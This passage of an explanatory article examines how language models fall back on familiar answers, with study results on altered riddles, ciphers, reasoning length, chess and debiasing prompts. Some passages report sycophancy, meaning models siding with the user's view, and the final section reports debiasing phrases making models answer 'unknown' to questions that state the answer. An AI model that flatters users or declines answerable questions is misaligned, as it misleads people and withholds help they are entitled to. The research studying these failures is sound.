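These rates are low, and memory may not explain all of them. Every reversed problem includes the original answer among its givens, like the 60 pencils above, so a model could be copying a number from the prompt. The highest rate comes from a cruder version of the method, which kept the original question and added the new one after it, so a model could give the original answer by responding to the first question in the prompt.

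The answers most likely to reflect a pull from memory are those in which the model alters its arithmetic to reach the original number, as in the earlier example that turned −1 into 20. On MATH-500, about 11% of the repeated answers contained inconsistent arithmetic, or roughly 3 in every 1,000 answers overall. Even these aren't conclusive, because a confused model can also make mistakes on the way to a number it has copied.

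After solving the originals, models from the same family were more likely to fail on the same reversed problems than models from different families. This is some indirect evidence that training data contributes to the failures, since difficulty alone would not produce such clusters. However, a shared architecture or later training could also explain them.

### Changing the story and the logic separately

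An altered problem can differ from the original in its story, the reasoning it needs, or both. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) varied the story and the reasoning separately, using puzzles about what people can work out from each other's knowledge.

The Muddy Children puzzle is the best known of these problems. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then asks in repeated rounds whether each child knows their own state. If two are muddy, neither knows in the first round, because each sees another muddy child. A single muddy child would have seen no mud and known at once, so in the second round both know that they are muddy.

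When every child can see all the others, a simple formula gives the first round in which the muddy children know:

round = k − q + 1

Here k is the number of muddy children and q is the minimum that the father announced. In the example, k is 2 and q is 1, so the answer is round 2.

The researchers kept this logic and changed the story, using three classic stories and four new ones. In one new story, gymnasts see everyone's competition result except their own. The researchers then changed the logic by letting each participant see only a random selection of the others. The formula no longer works in these partial-view puzzles, and the model has to track which combinations remain possible. The announcement there was always that at least eight of the ten participants had the property in question, which initially leaves 56 combinations.

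With 100 puzzles for each story and type of view, the benchmark has 1,400 in total. The table gives scores between 0 and 1, which penalise both missed correct answers and wrong ones:

| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
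| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing only the story made little difference when participants could see everyone else. Every model scored lower when participants had only a partial view. Gabay and colleagues think this suggests that the models depend on recognising a familiar type of puzzle, but they accept that partial-view puzzles are more complex, which could also explain the lower scores.

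GPT-5's results with partial views are more revealing because the logic there was the same for every story. The model scored 0.34 with the classic stories and 0.56 with the new ones. The researchers suggest that the classic stories triggered associations that no longer applied, much as the cowboy's Sunday might. But a familiar setting doesn't lower every model's score, since GPT-5 nano did better with the classic stories.

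The small effect of a new story seems to conflict with the large drop on disguised probability puzzles. One likely reason is that the new stories in *Beyond Memorization* keep the announcement, the repeated rounds and the final question in almost the same form, so the puzzle stays easy to recognise. Selection may also have contributed, because the main analysis covered only four models that had already mastered the standard Muddy Children puzzle. Gabay and colleagues tested nine models but excluded the other five, including Claude Opus 4.6, because they did no better than chance on that version.

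### Whether expecting a trick is rational

Almost every riddle online has a trick. On one view, it is therefore reasonable for a model to look for a trick whenever a question sounds like a riddle, and testing it on altered riddles penalises it for learning accurate statistics.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 questions phrased like riddles have a trick, so the prior favours a trick by 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a model should still answer literally if the exact wording is more than 19 times as likely to come from someone who means it literally as from someone telling the riddle. Someone telling the cowboy riddle would write "Monday" only by mistake. Assuming a trick is therefore justified only if people misquote riddles far more often than they ask literal questions in the same form.

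A reader might reasonably suspect a slip, because "How is that possible?" is an odd thing to ask about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves the next day. The most helpful response would probably say that nothing needs explaining as written, then mention the horse in case the person meant the original riddle. The models in *The Riddle Riddle* had little chance to do this because the prompt demanded one definitive answer. The researchers also excluded responses whose approach they could not classify, including those that gave several answers.

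Fascendini and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They reply that it makes no difference whether the behaviour is called pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the models don't check whether the content of the question calls for a trick. They are right that the label makes no difference, since even an accurate rule can mislead, as with the areas of France and Brazil.

Most of the models gave the changed detail too little weight, though it did affect their approach. They relied on a trick for 82.7% of genuine riddles and 49.7% of altered ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimated share on altered riddles was only 3.4%.

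### Ambiguous questions and stated facts

A prior can reasonably fill a gap that the text leaves open. It becomes a source of error when it replaces something the text says. Both happen among the altered riddles:

| Altered riddle | Familiar answer | Is it consistent with the text? | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday | The horse is called Sunday | Yes, though it explains nothing | Right |
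| Two fathers and two sons catch four fish, enough for one each | They are three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson | Yes, with one fish left over | Wrong |
| At night, with the street lights working, a driver avoids a black dog | It was daytime | No | Wrong |
| A horse on a 5-metre rope tied to a post reaches food 3 metres away | The rope wasn't tied to anything | No | Wrong |

Answering "daytime" when the question says "at night" is wrong however the question is read. The three-person family is harder to fault because nothing in the text rules it out. The scoring counts both as errors, so the error rate may overstate how often the models contradict the text.

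Rakshit, Hu and colleagues make a similar point about tests of language comprehension in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements*. They found that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions where it might be appropriate to go beyond the literal wording. Marking every non-literal answer to these questions wrong would count ordinary habits of conversation as faults in a model.

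Ozeki and colleagues avoided this problem in their logic tests by giving every inference two labels, one for formal validity and one for everyday acceptability. For example, standard deontic logic, which deals with obligations, allows inferring "you must tell the truth or lie" from "you must tell the truth", but few people would accept that inference. Altered riddles could also have two labels, so that a reasonable guess about what someone meant would not count as a failure to read.

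Narrowing the question is another way to reduce ambiguity. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and revised the wording whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer. They also turned 43 of the more open-ended variants into questions with fewer possible answers. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The familiar explanation is that the river is frozen. The open question was how the dog crossed, and the narrower one was whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

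The heat makes ice unlikely, so the bald dog is evidently the intended answer. But few readers would think of it unprompted, and a model could get the open version wrong through lack of imagination as easily as by repeating a memorized answer. The same caution applies to the study's overall results, in which six commercial models scored nearly perfectly on the original puzzles but between 30% and 60% on the variants.

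Always preferring the literal reading would cause other errors. *XYBench* (2026) tests models on requests based on a misconception, such as asking how to extract data from XML, a structured file format, with complex text-search patterns that suit it poorly. An expert would suggest a better tool, but the models often failed to address what the user needed.

Models can also be too literal with "if" statements. "If you're hungry, there's soup on the stove" normally means that there is soup whether or not the listener is hungry. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models struggle with such implied meanings and default to the literal meaning when the two compete. The errors on altered riddles are therefore more likely to come from the riddles' resemblance to a familiar kind of question than from a general tendency toward inventive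 readings.

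## Whether longer reasoning removes the bias

The models that looked for tricks in altered riddles had to answer without a long chain of thought, so they might have done better with longer reasoning. On other tasks, longer reasoning usually reduces the bias but often doesn't remove it. A model can work out the right answer and still go back to the familiar one.

### How written steps help

A chain of thought can turn a rare problem into a series of common ones. Decoding "wxec" with a shift of four is an unusual task, but each step only requires finding the letter four places earlier in the alphabet, so w becomes s, x becomes t, e becomes a and c becomes y. If the model can do each step well, the prior has less influence, as the Bayesian argument predicts.

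Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this by having GPT-4 decode seven-letter words whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet, using all 25 possible shifts. When GPT-4 answered directly, for most shifts it got nothing right. Decoding one letter at a time raised its average accuracy to 32%. In an equivalent task with numbers, where each step was a small sum, its accuracy was nearly perfect.

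Writing out the steps also lets a model refer back to letters it has already decoded. To test whether the written content mattered, Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to follow the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers, even when the prompt told the model to think of each letter silently.

Newer models also benefit from longer reasoning. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted the letters in a word correctly in 80.3% of 3,000 attempts without reasoning and in 99.3% with high reasoning effort. The two Claude models made no mistakes with or without it, and no model did worse with reasoning on any of the five test items.

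In Avena and colleagues' probability tests, explicit reasoning helped modestly on textbook exercises and much more on counterintuitive problems. This pattern would be expected if reasoning protects against a misleading first reaction, but the models also had little room to improve on the textbook exercises because their scores were already close to perfect.

### When the last step goes wrong

The prior can also affect the steps of a chain of reasoning and the answer that follows them. Suppose GPT-4 correctly decodes the letters S, T, A and Z. It may still write "stay" instead of the correct answer, "staz", because "stay" is far more common.

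Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's chains with its final answers, using 100 words for each row of this table:

| Shift | Correct answer | All letters in the chain correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common word | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | Nonsense word | 21% | 8% |
| 13 | Common word | 16% | 70% |
| 13 | Nonsense word | 16% | 26% |

With a shift of thirteen, GPT-4 decoded the letters equally well for common and nonsense words, so the 44-point gap in final accuracy arose after it had written out the letters. Its bias toward likely words corrected many faulty reasoning chains when the answer was a common word, but caused errors when the answer was nonsense. With a shift of four, 14 of the 21 correct chains for nonsense words ended in a wrong answer.

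GPT-4 gave better final answers on the thirteen-place cipher even though its reasoning chains were no better. The researchers suggest that it had partly memorised this cipher, so it could also go straight from the coded word to the answer.

### What training for reasoning changed in o1

GPT-4 wrote these chains because a prompt asked for them, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, writes them unprompted. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1 on some of the tasks GPT-4 had struggled with. OpenAI hid the chains but disclosed their length in tokens, which provided a second measure of difficulty.

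Accuracy improved most on rare tasks. GPT-4 scored only 3% when joining the second letters of words, while o1 scored 99.9%, close to its 100% for first letters. Scores this high can hide a difference between common and rare tasks, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. It decoded shift ciphers of twelve and thirteen about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did worse on the rarer shift of twelve when the answer was less probable.

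The probability of the answer also had a large effect. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% when the answer was least probable to 92% when it was most probable. In all four tasks where the researchers varied this probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for improbable answers. It also used far more tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, even where its accuracy was nearly the same, but this was not true of the other three pairs of tasks.

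OpenAI hid the chains, so nobody outside the company could see where the errors arose. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the prior could affect how the model writes each chain. It could also affect how the model chooses between several possible chains, if it rated the one with the more familiar answer as more plausible.

The o1 preview is long out of date, so its scores don't show how current models perform. *CipherBank* (2025), a later test with different ciphers, included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found that models often failed to decode names. This fits the same pattern, because names are harder to predict than ordinary words, but the test doesn't repeat the o1 experiment.

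Small models can still be strongly biased toward remembered facts after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.8% on a balanced set of problems and 41.2% on problems whose premises contradicted known facts. In one reasoning chain examined in the paper, the model recited what it remembered instead of applying the new premise.

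### First guesses that steer the rest

Later reasoning steps depend on earlier ones, so a preference the model has before it starts reasoning can shape the whole chain. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measured how strongly Mistral 7B favoured one answer to a common-sense question before it reasoned. When the preference was strong, the model wrote shorter chains with fewer reasons for rejecting the other options, so the reasoning mostly justified the first guess instead of testing it.

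Early mistakes are also harder to recover from. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step sharply reduced final accuracy. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), errors placed early in a chain carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for late ones. Some of that difference comes from the number of steps remaining and the difficulty of the tasks.

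Reasoning models often write "wait" and "alternatively", but real changes of direction seem to be uncommon. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them in about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Accuracy was usually lower in those solutions, but the change of direction may not be the cause, since a model is more likely to change direction when its solution is already going wrong.

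A wrong answer supplied in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Avena and colleagues added another model's mistaken solution to the prompt and presented it as the user's own opinion, accuracy fell by an average of 34% relative to its original level. Models with explicit reasoning were not clearly better at resisting the suggestion.

### Measuring, removing and injecting a first guess

When asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 may correctly count three, then express doubt and count again. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace this doubt to a guess, in this case two, that the model forms before it starts to reason.

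To measure the guess, they inserted text that ended the model's reasoning before it began and asked for an immediate answer. They collected 64 of these guesses per question and compared them with the answer the model gave after reasoning normally. For numerical questions, the distance was the average absolute difference between the guesses and the reasoned answer. If half the guesses were 2, half were 3 and the reasoned answer was 3, the distance would be 0.5.

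The guesses were often poor, but reasoning usually corrected them. On a letter-counting task in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 55.8% of the time, and its answer after reasoning was right 99.2% of the time. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 3.3% and 76.7%. Correcting a bad guess took longer reasoning, though. Across three models and three tasks, responses were 21 to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guess was furthest from the final answer. The models took about as long to reach a first answer in both halves, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference.

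Dang and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of the guess from a 14-billion-parameter model. As soon as the model had stated an answer in its chain, they deleted the question from the prompt and let it continue. On the 2024 AIME, responses had averaged 10,796 tokens, with the first answer after about 5,023. Deleting the question cut the average to 7,706:

reduction in later reasoning = (10,796 − 7,706) ÷ (10,796 − 5,023) = 53.5%

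The reduction was between 31% and 53.5% across five sets of problems. Accuracy hardly changed on letter counting and rose from 37% to 47% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of only three problems out of 30. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that, without the question, the model also can't check its work against what it was asked, so it might stop sooner even if it had never made a guess.

In a cleaner test, the researchers injected a guess by fine-tuning the model on 50 rewordings of a statement that gave a particular letter count, then asked it for that count. As a control, they used statements about other words.

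| Guess injected | Average length, control | Average length, injected | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 356 tokens | 455 tokens | 89.5% | 83.4% |
| Right | 601 tokens | 412 tokens | 67.0% | 76.6% |

A memorised wrong answer therefore made the model reason for longer yet get more questions wrong. Attention may explain this effect. When the model was about to write a word such as "wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level, which Dang and colleagues think brings back the memorised answer.

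Mistral's chains were shorter when its preferences were strong, while here chains were longer when the guesses were bad. Both could be true, because a model has little reason to continue when its steps agree with its guess, but may keep going back over them when they conflict with it. The same conflict might explain why o1 used more tokens for improbable answers, but no one measured o1's guesses.

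Methods that shorten reasoning don't solve the problem. Dang and colleagues tried four of them on letter counting. All four shortened responses, but they were still 27 to 46% longer with bad guesses than with good ones. The method that did best on letter counting lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 63% to 50%.

### Seeing the exception and overriding it

A model's explanation sometimes shows it setting aside its own estimate to follow a pattern. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, showed five models screenshots of web pages in which one item in a repeated series was 10% or 20% larger or smaller than the others. The accompanying code gave the size of the other items as 100% and left the odd one's size blank. The models filled in 100% for about 70% of the altered boxes and 80% of the altered text. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated a box's width at 118%,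 noted that this rounds to 120%, and then answered 100% to match the pattern.

In 237 cases, a model wrongly answered 100% and gave an explanation. Only 15% of these explanations described the item as different, while 59% described it as matching its neighbours and 26% mentioned only the code. Such explicit overrides made up 45% of the cases from Claude Opus 4.6, but that is only 10 of 22 explanations.

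ChatGPT-5.3 showed less bias when it reasoned longer, up to a point. With no reasoning tokens, it answered "100%" in 93% of cases. With around 64 tokens, it did so in 41% of cases, and longer reasoning barely lowered that rate further. Accuracy reached only 21%, so many of the answers other than "100%" were also wrong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the model chose how long to reason. It may have reasoned longer when the odd item was easier to see.

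These tests put the repeated pattern in the prompt, so they are less direct evidence about training data than altered riddles are. Models may still have learned in training to assume that neighbouring items match, which is usually correct on real web pages.

### Chess positions far from known games

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used chess to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems, because its rules are the same in every position. They assembled 500 positions of each of three kinds: well-known openings, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces on random squares. For each position, GPT-5 chose one move at minimal reasoning effort and one at moderate effort.

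A chess program scored every move by its centipawn loss, the value it gave away in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. Some of the averages below follow from the published percentages:

| Position | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Reduction | Tokens, moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known opening | about 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 |
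| After random moves | about 493 | about 72 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Pieces on random squares | about 846 | 299 | 65% | 16,953 |

Reasoning reduced the loss in every type of position, but the loss on random boards rose from about 16 to about 25 times the loss in openings. Pleiss and colleagues infer that chains of thought mainly amplify what a model has memorised. Their figures don't support such a strong conclusion. In absolute terms, the gap between openings and random boards shrank from about 795 points to 287. The largest percentage reduction came in the positions after random moves, none of which appeared in a large database of master games. The cap of 1,000 also limited how large the measured loss at minimal effort could be.

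Random boards may be harder to play well, so illegal moves are better evidence. A player who had fully learned the rules would not break them more often because the board looked strange. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash chose an illegal move in 0.2% of openings and 51.6% of random boards. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%. GPT-5 made illegal moves less often with moderate reasoning effort, so part of this failure was correctable.

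### Asking for more effort

The chess experiment used OpenAI's own setting for moderate effort. Asking for more effort in the prompt does much less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. They then repeated the test with a prompt that demanded maximum reasoning effort, the most effective of several they had tried.

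| Model | Prompt | Tokens, alone | Tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Standard | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Maximum effort | 28,755 | 15,960 | 74.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Standard | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maximum effort | 10,624 | 7,198 | 73.8% | 70.9% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Standard | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
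| gpt-oss 120B | Maximum effort | 27,525 | 13,494 | 73.9% | 61.8% |

When the models saw only the problems, the prompt lengthened reasoning by about 15% in two models and not at all in the third, and accuracy rose by at most about one point. The irrelevant text shortened reasoning by roughly the same proportion with either prompt. Accuracy after the Shakespeare extract rose for two models and fell for the third, but differences of two or three points could be chance.

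The extract mostly cut the checking that follows a first answer. In a test with Qwen3 32B on easier problems, it shortened reasoning by 12% before the first answer and by 36% after it. This result qualifies the finding that a model can lose much of its later reasoning without harm, because in Rodionov and colleagues' tests accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems, where later checks may be more useful.

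Adding a sentence that called for a full check to the end of Gemma's reasoning raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3%. When the researchers also removed the Shakespeare extract from the prompt, accuracy reached 71.8%. Removing irrelevant text from a prompt may help more than asking the model to think harder. But the study measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how either change affects the bias toward familiar answers.

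*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) addresses that question more directly, using sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12 but the familiar base-10 answer is 9. Models usually worked through the problems without going back to check. Making the response start with a word such as "Okay", which tends to lead into a more careful style, improved performance by up to 60%. The same style made results worse on simple factual questions.

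### Familiar answers and open problems

Such errors in counting letters or reading riddles may seem hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical achievements in 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

Great ability and a leaning toward the familiar can coexist, though, partly because the two kinds of task punish the leaning differently. An open problem has no well-known solution for the model to repeat. It may still favour familiar methods, but a proof can be checked, so failed attempts cost only time and computing power. Suppose that just 1 attempt in 100 abandons the familiar method and succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is:

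1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

Someone who asks the same model an everyday question usually gets one attempt and has no proof checker. At the same success rate, that attempt would be right 1% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts would not help if the wrong ones all gave the same familiar answer.

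## Warning the model about a bias, or hiding what triggers it

A prompt can warn the model about a specific bias or tell it to ignore whatever triggers the bias, whereas asking it to think harder doesn't tell it what might go wrong. Another option is to remove the trigger from the prompt before the model answers. Removal has worked better in experiments that compared the two approaches, but it is often impossible because the trigger is part of the question.

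### Why an instruction to ignore something can fail

Suppose a user asks which American actor also plays in the band Dogstar, and adds that it might be Johnny Depp. The correct answer is Keanu Reeves. Telling the model to ignore the user's guess still leaves Depp's name in the text it predicts its answer from. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) reports that biasing cues in a prompt significantly increase a model's attention to the wrong answer.

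To follow the instruction perfectly, the model would have to predict how it would have answered a prompt it never received. If it corrects too little, some bias remains, and if it corrects too much, it becomes biased the other way. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares this to hindsight bias, people's difficulty in working out what they would have thought before they learned a fact.

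Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested both approaches on Llama 2 70B, which is now obsolete. They used 200 factual questions, each with a comment in which the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one. To hide the opinion, they had the model rewrite the prompt without it, then answer the rewritten version.

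| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with a request for an unbiased answer | 71.7% |
| Rewritten version added, original kept | 74.5% |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3% |
| Question that never included an opinion | 82.0% |

Keeping the original prompt lowered accuracy by almost six points, even though the model also had a clean version. Asking for an unbiased answer worked least well when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy on those questions was 38%, compared with 82% without the suggestion.

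### A warning that names the bias

*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) is an early test of warnings. It borrows two methods that researchers use to reduce bias in crowdworkers. AwaRe ("awareness reminder") names the bias, as in "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." SoPro ("social projection") asks for the answer most people would give.

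The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose the better answer from pairs of answers to 50 questions. They ran each comparison twice, changing one irrelevant feature between runs, such as the order of the answers or which answer most people were said to prefer. In most rows of this table, the score is the share of pairs in which the model followed the irrelevant feature both times. For length, it is the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer answer, minus one half.

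| Bias toward | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with AwaRe | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with AwaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supposed majority choice | 0.524 | 0.260 | 0.214 | 0.142 |
| The answer listed first | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.043 |
| The answer listed second | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| The answer labelled as the model's own | 0.076 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| The answer with an irrelevant detail | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
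| The longer answer | 0.096 | 0.119 | 0.031 | −0.011 |

The sixth bias was a change in judgement when the prompt revealed which models had written the answers. AwaRe reduced it slightly in GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference in GPT-4.

The majority claim was the only bias on which AwaRe improved both models by a large amount, though the paper's abstract says it mitigates "these biases". SoPro made that bias worse, raising GPT-3.5's score to 0.955. This is unsurprising, because SoPro asks what most people would choose and the prompt had just supplied an answer.

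The scoring also can't detect overcorrection. A model that always rejected the supposed majority choice would score 0 on that bias, the same as a model that ignored the claim. And AwaRe only works if the user already knows which bias to name.

Later models have given similarly mixed results. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Debiasing prompts made choices in opinion surveys much less dependent on the order of the options, improving the score by 40.5 points. On judgement problems, such as estimates that an irrelevant number can sway, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Order effects hardly changed on comparisons from the benchmark that Sumita and colleagues had used. But Huang and colleagues define the effect as the score with a neutral prompt minus the score with a biased one, so some of the 40.5 points may come from the biased prompt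 lowering the score.

A warning could also work for reasons unrelated to its content. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note didn't mention any bias, but bias fell in almost all the models tested. A fair test of a warning should therefore compare it with a note like this.

### Showing the model its own blind answer

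Christian and Mazor built their experiment around a model's answer when it can't see the trigger. From an existing dataset, they adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender, plus a blind version that stated neither. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1, and measured each answer in log odds:

log odds = ln(P(yes) ÷ P(no))

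A value of 0 means that both answers are equally likely. Stating race and gender moved this value by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. If both answers were equally likely at first, shifts of that size would raise the probability of "yes" to 79% for Qwen and 98% for GPT-4.1. If the model was already almost certain, though, the same shift might not change its answer.

The researchers then tried three instructions. They also tried putting a redacted copy of the case in the conversation and telling the model to consider only that. The table shows the average distance from the blind answer:

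| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted copy added, original still visible | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt moved the models' answers further from the blind ones, even though the differences between groups shrank. The instructions partly reduced those differences, and with the redacted copy they were no longer significant. But the answers also shifted for everyone. When told to ignore race and gender, for example, both models became more likely to say yes than when they were blind.

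Some individual decisions overcorrected. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67. When asked what it would decide without knowing race and gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95.

Finally, the researchers gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. Their redactions were often poor, with gendered pronouns remaining in 78% of Qwen's calls and 33% of GPT-4.1's. The researchers therefore supplied a properly redacted prompt and the copy's answer themselves. They calculated the final probability like this:

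P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes | copy said yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes | copy said no)

Suppose that the blind copy answers yes 80% of the time and the full model follows it 95% of the time, whether the copy's answer is yes or no. The full model then answers yes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time, close to the blind 80%. In the experiment, both models mostly followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than they had been without any instruction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant.

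The method works because the models defer to the copy, so it is only as good as the copy's answer. When the researchers showed the models each of the two possible answers, including ones the blind copy would rarely have given, the models tended to follow whichever they saw, possibly just because they trust the tool.

A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, by presenting 60 disputes from each side's point of view. Support for a position was higher when the user held it, by an average of 16.10 in log odds for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. With instructions meant to counter the bias, Qwen's shift stayed above 11. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side, with a shift of −5.94.

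The blind copy's answer reduced sycophancy much more than the instructions did, but didn't eliminate it. Qwen followed the copy's answer 94% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 89% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 did so 83% and 76% of the time. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the user's side still influenced the models, because they had the full prompt when they gave their final answers.

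Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but could backfire. Having them consider the answer under the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models tested.

### When the trigger is the question itself

A prompt can leave out a loan applicant's race, or which side of a dispute is the user's, and the question still makes sense. But if a model mentions the horse in the altered cowboy riddle, the trigger is the story of the cowboy, which can't be removed without removing the question. A blind copy of the model would not help either, because it would need the same story and has the same weights, so it would produce the same memorized solution. Replacing familiar names with symbols can remove some triggers, but this rewrites the problem instead of hiding part of it.

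The case against instructions carries over better than the case for blinding. A model told to forget a famous solution still has to predict how it would answer without that knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested a similar request by having nine models, including GPT-5.1, forecast events as if it were the start of 2023. Some outcomes were in the models' training data and others came too late to be. The researchers scored each forecast like this:

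Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If the models could set their knowledge aside, they should have done equally well on both sets of questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the heavier coverage of events such as elections. If they are right, models have more trouble ignoring facts that appear more often in their training data.

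The two sets might also have differed in difficulty, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. The models had similar scores on questions that neither one's training data could have covered.

Reasoning models had larger gaps than the others, even though 98.8% of their chains of thought didn't refer to later events. Evidently, a model can use what it knows without mentioning it. This affects how to interpret *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model playing a character can withhold what the character can't know. Most of the six proprietary models could, while the 11 open-weight models mostly failed. Stronger models may be better at following instructions to withhold facts, but it is easier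 to leave a fact out of a reply than to keep it from influencing the reply.

Sometimes part of what triggers a bias can be removed without changing the question. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but averaged 17% on the altered ones and gave the answer that fit the original 76% of the time. Telling them to rely only on the image helped marginally. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38% and cut the answers that fit the original to 35%. Some of that gain may have come from a plain background making counting easier, and the dog, which is also part of the trigger, had to stay in the picture because the question was about it.

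### Gains that come from not answering

A warning can also make a model so cautious that it stops answering. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A question might describe an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi by phone, and ask who found it difficult. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't reveal who did, so the correct answer is "unknown". The clear version includes that information.

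| Model | Prompt | Ambiguous questions right | Clear questions right | Clear questions answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 36% | 77% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | Debiasing phrase added | 90% | 17% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 79% | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Debiasing phrase added | 93% | 53% | 44% |
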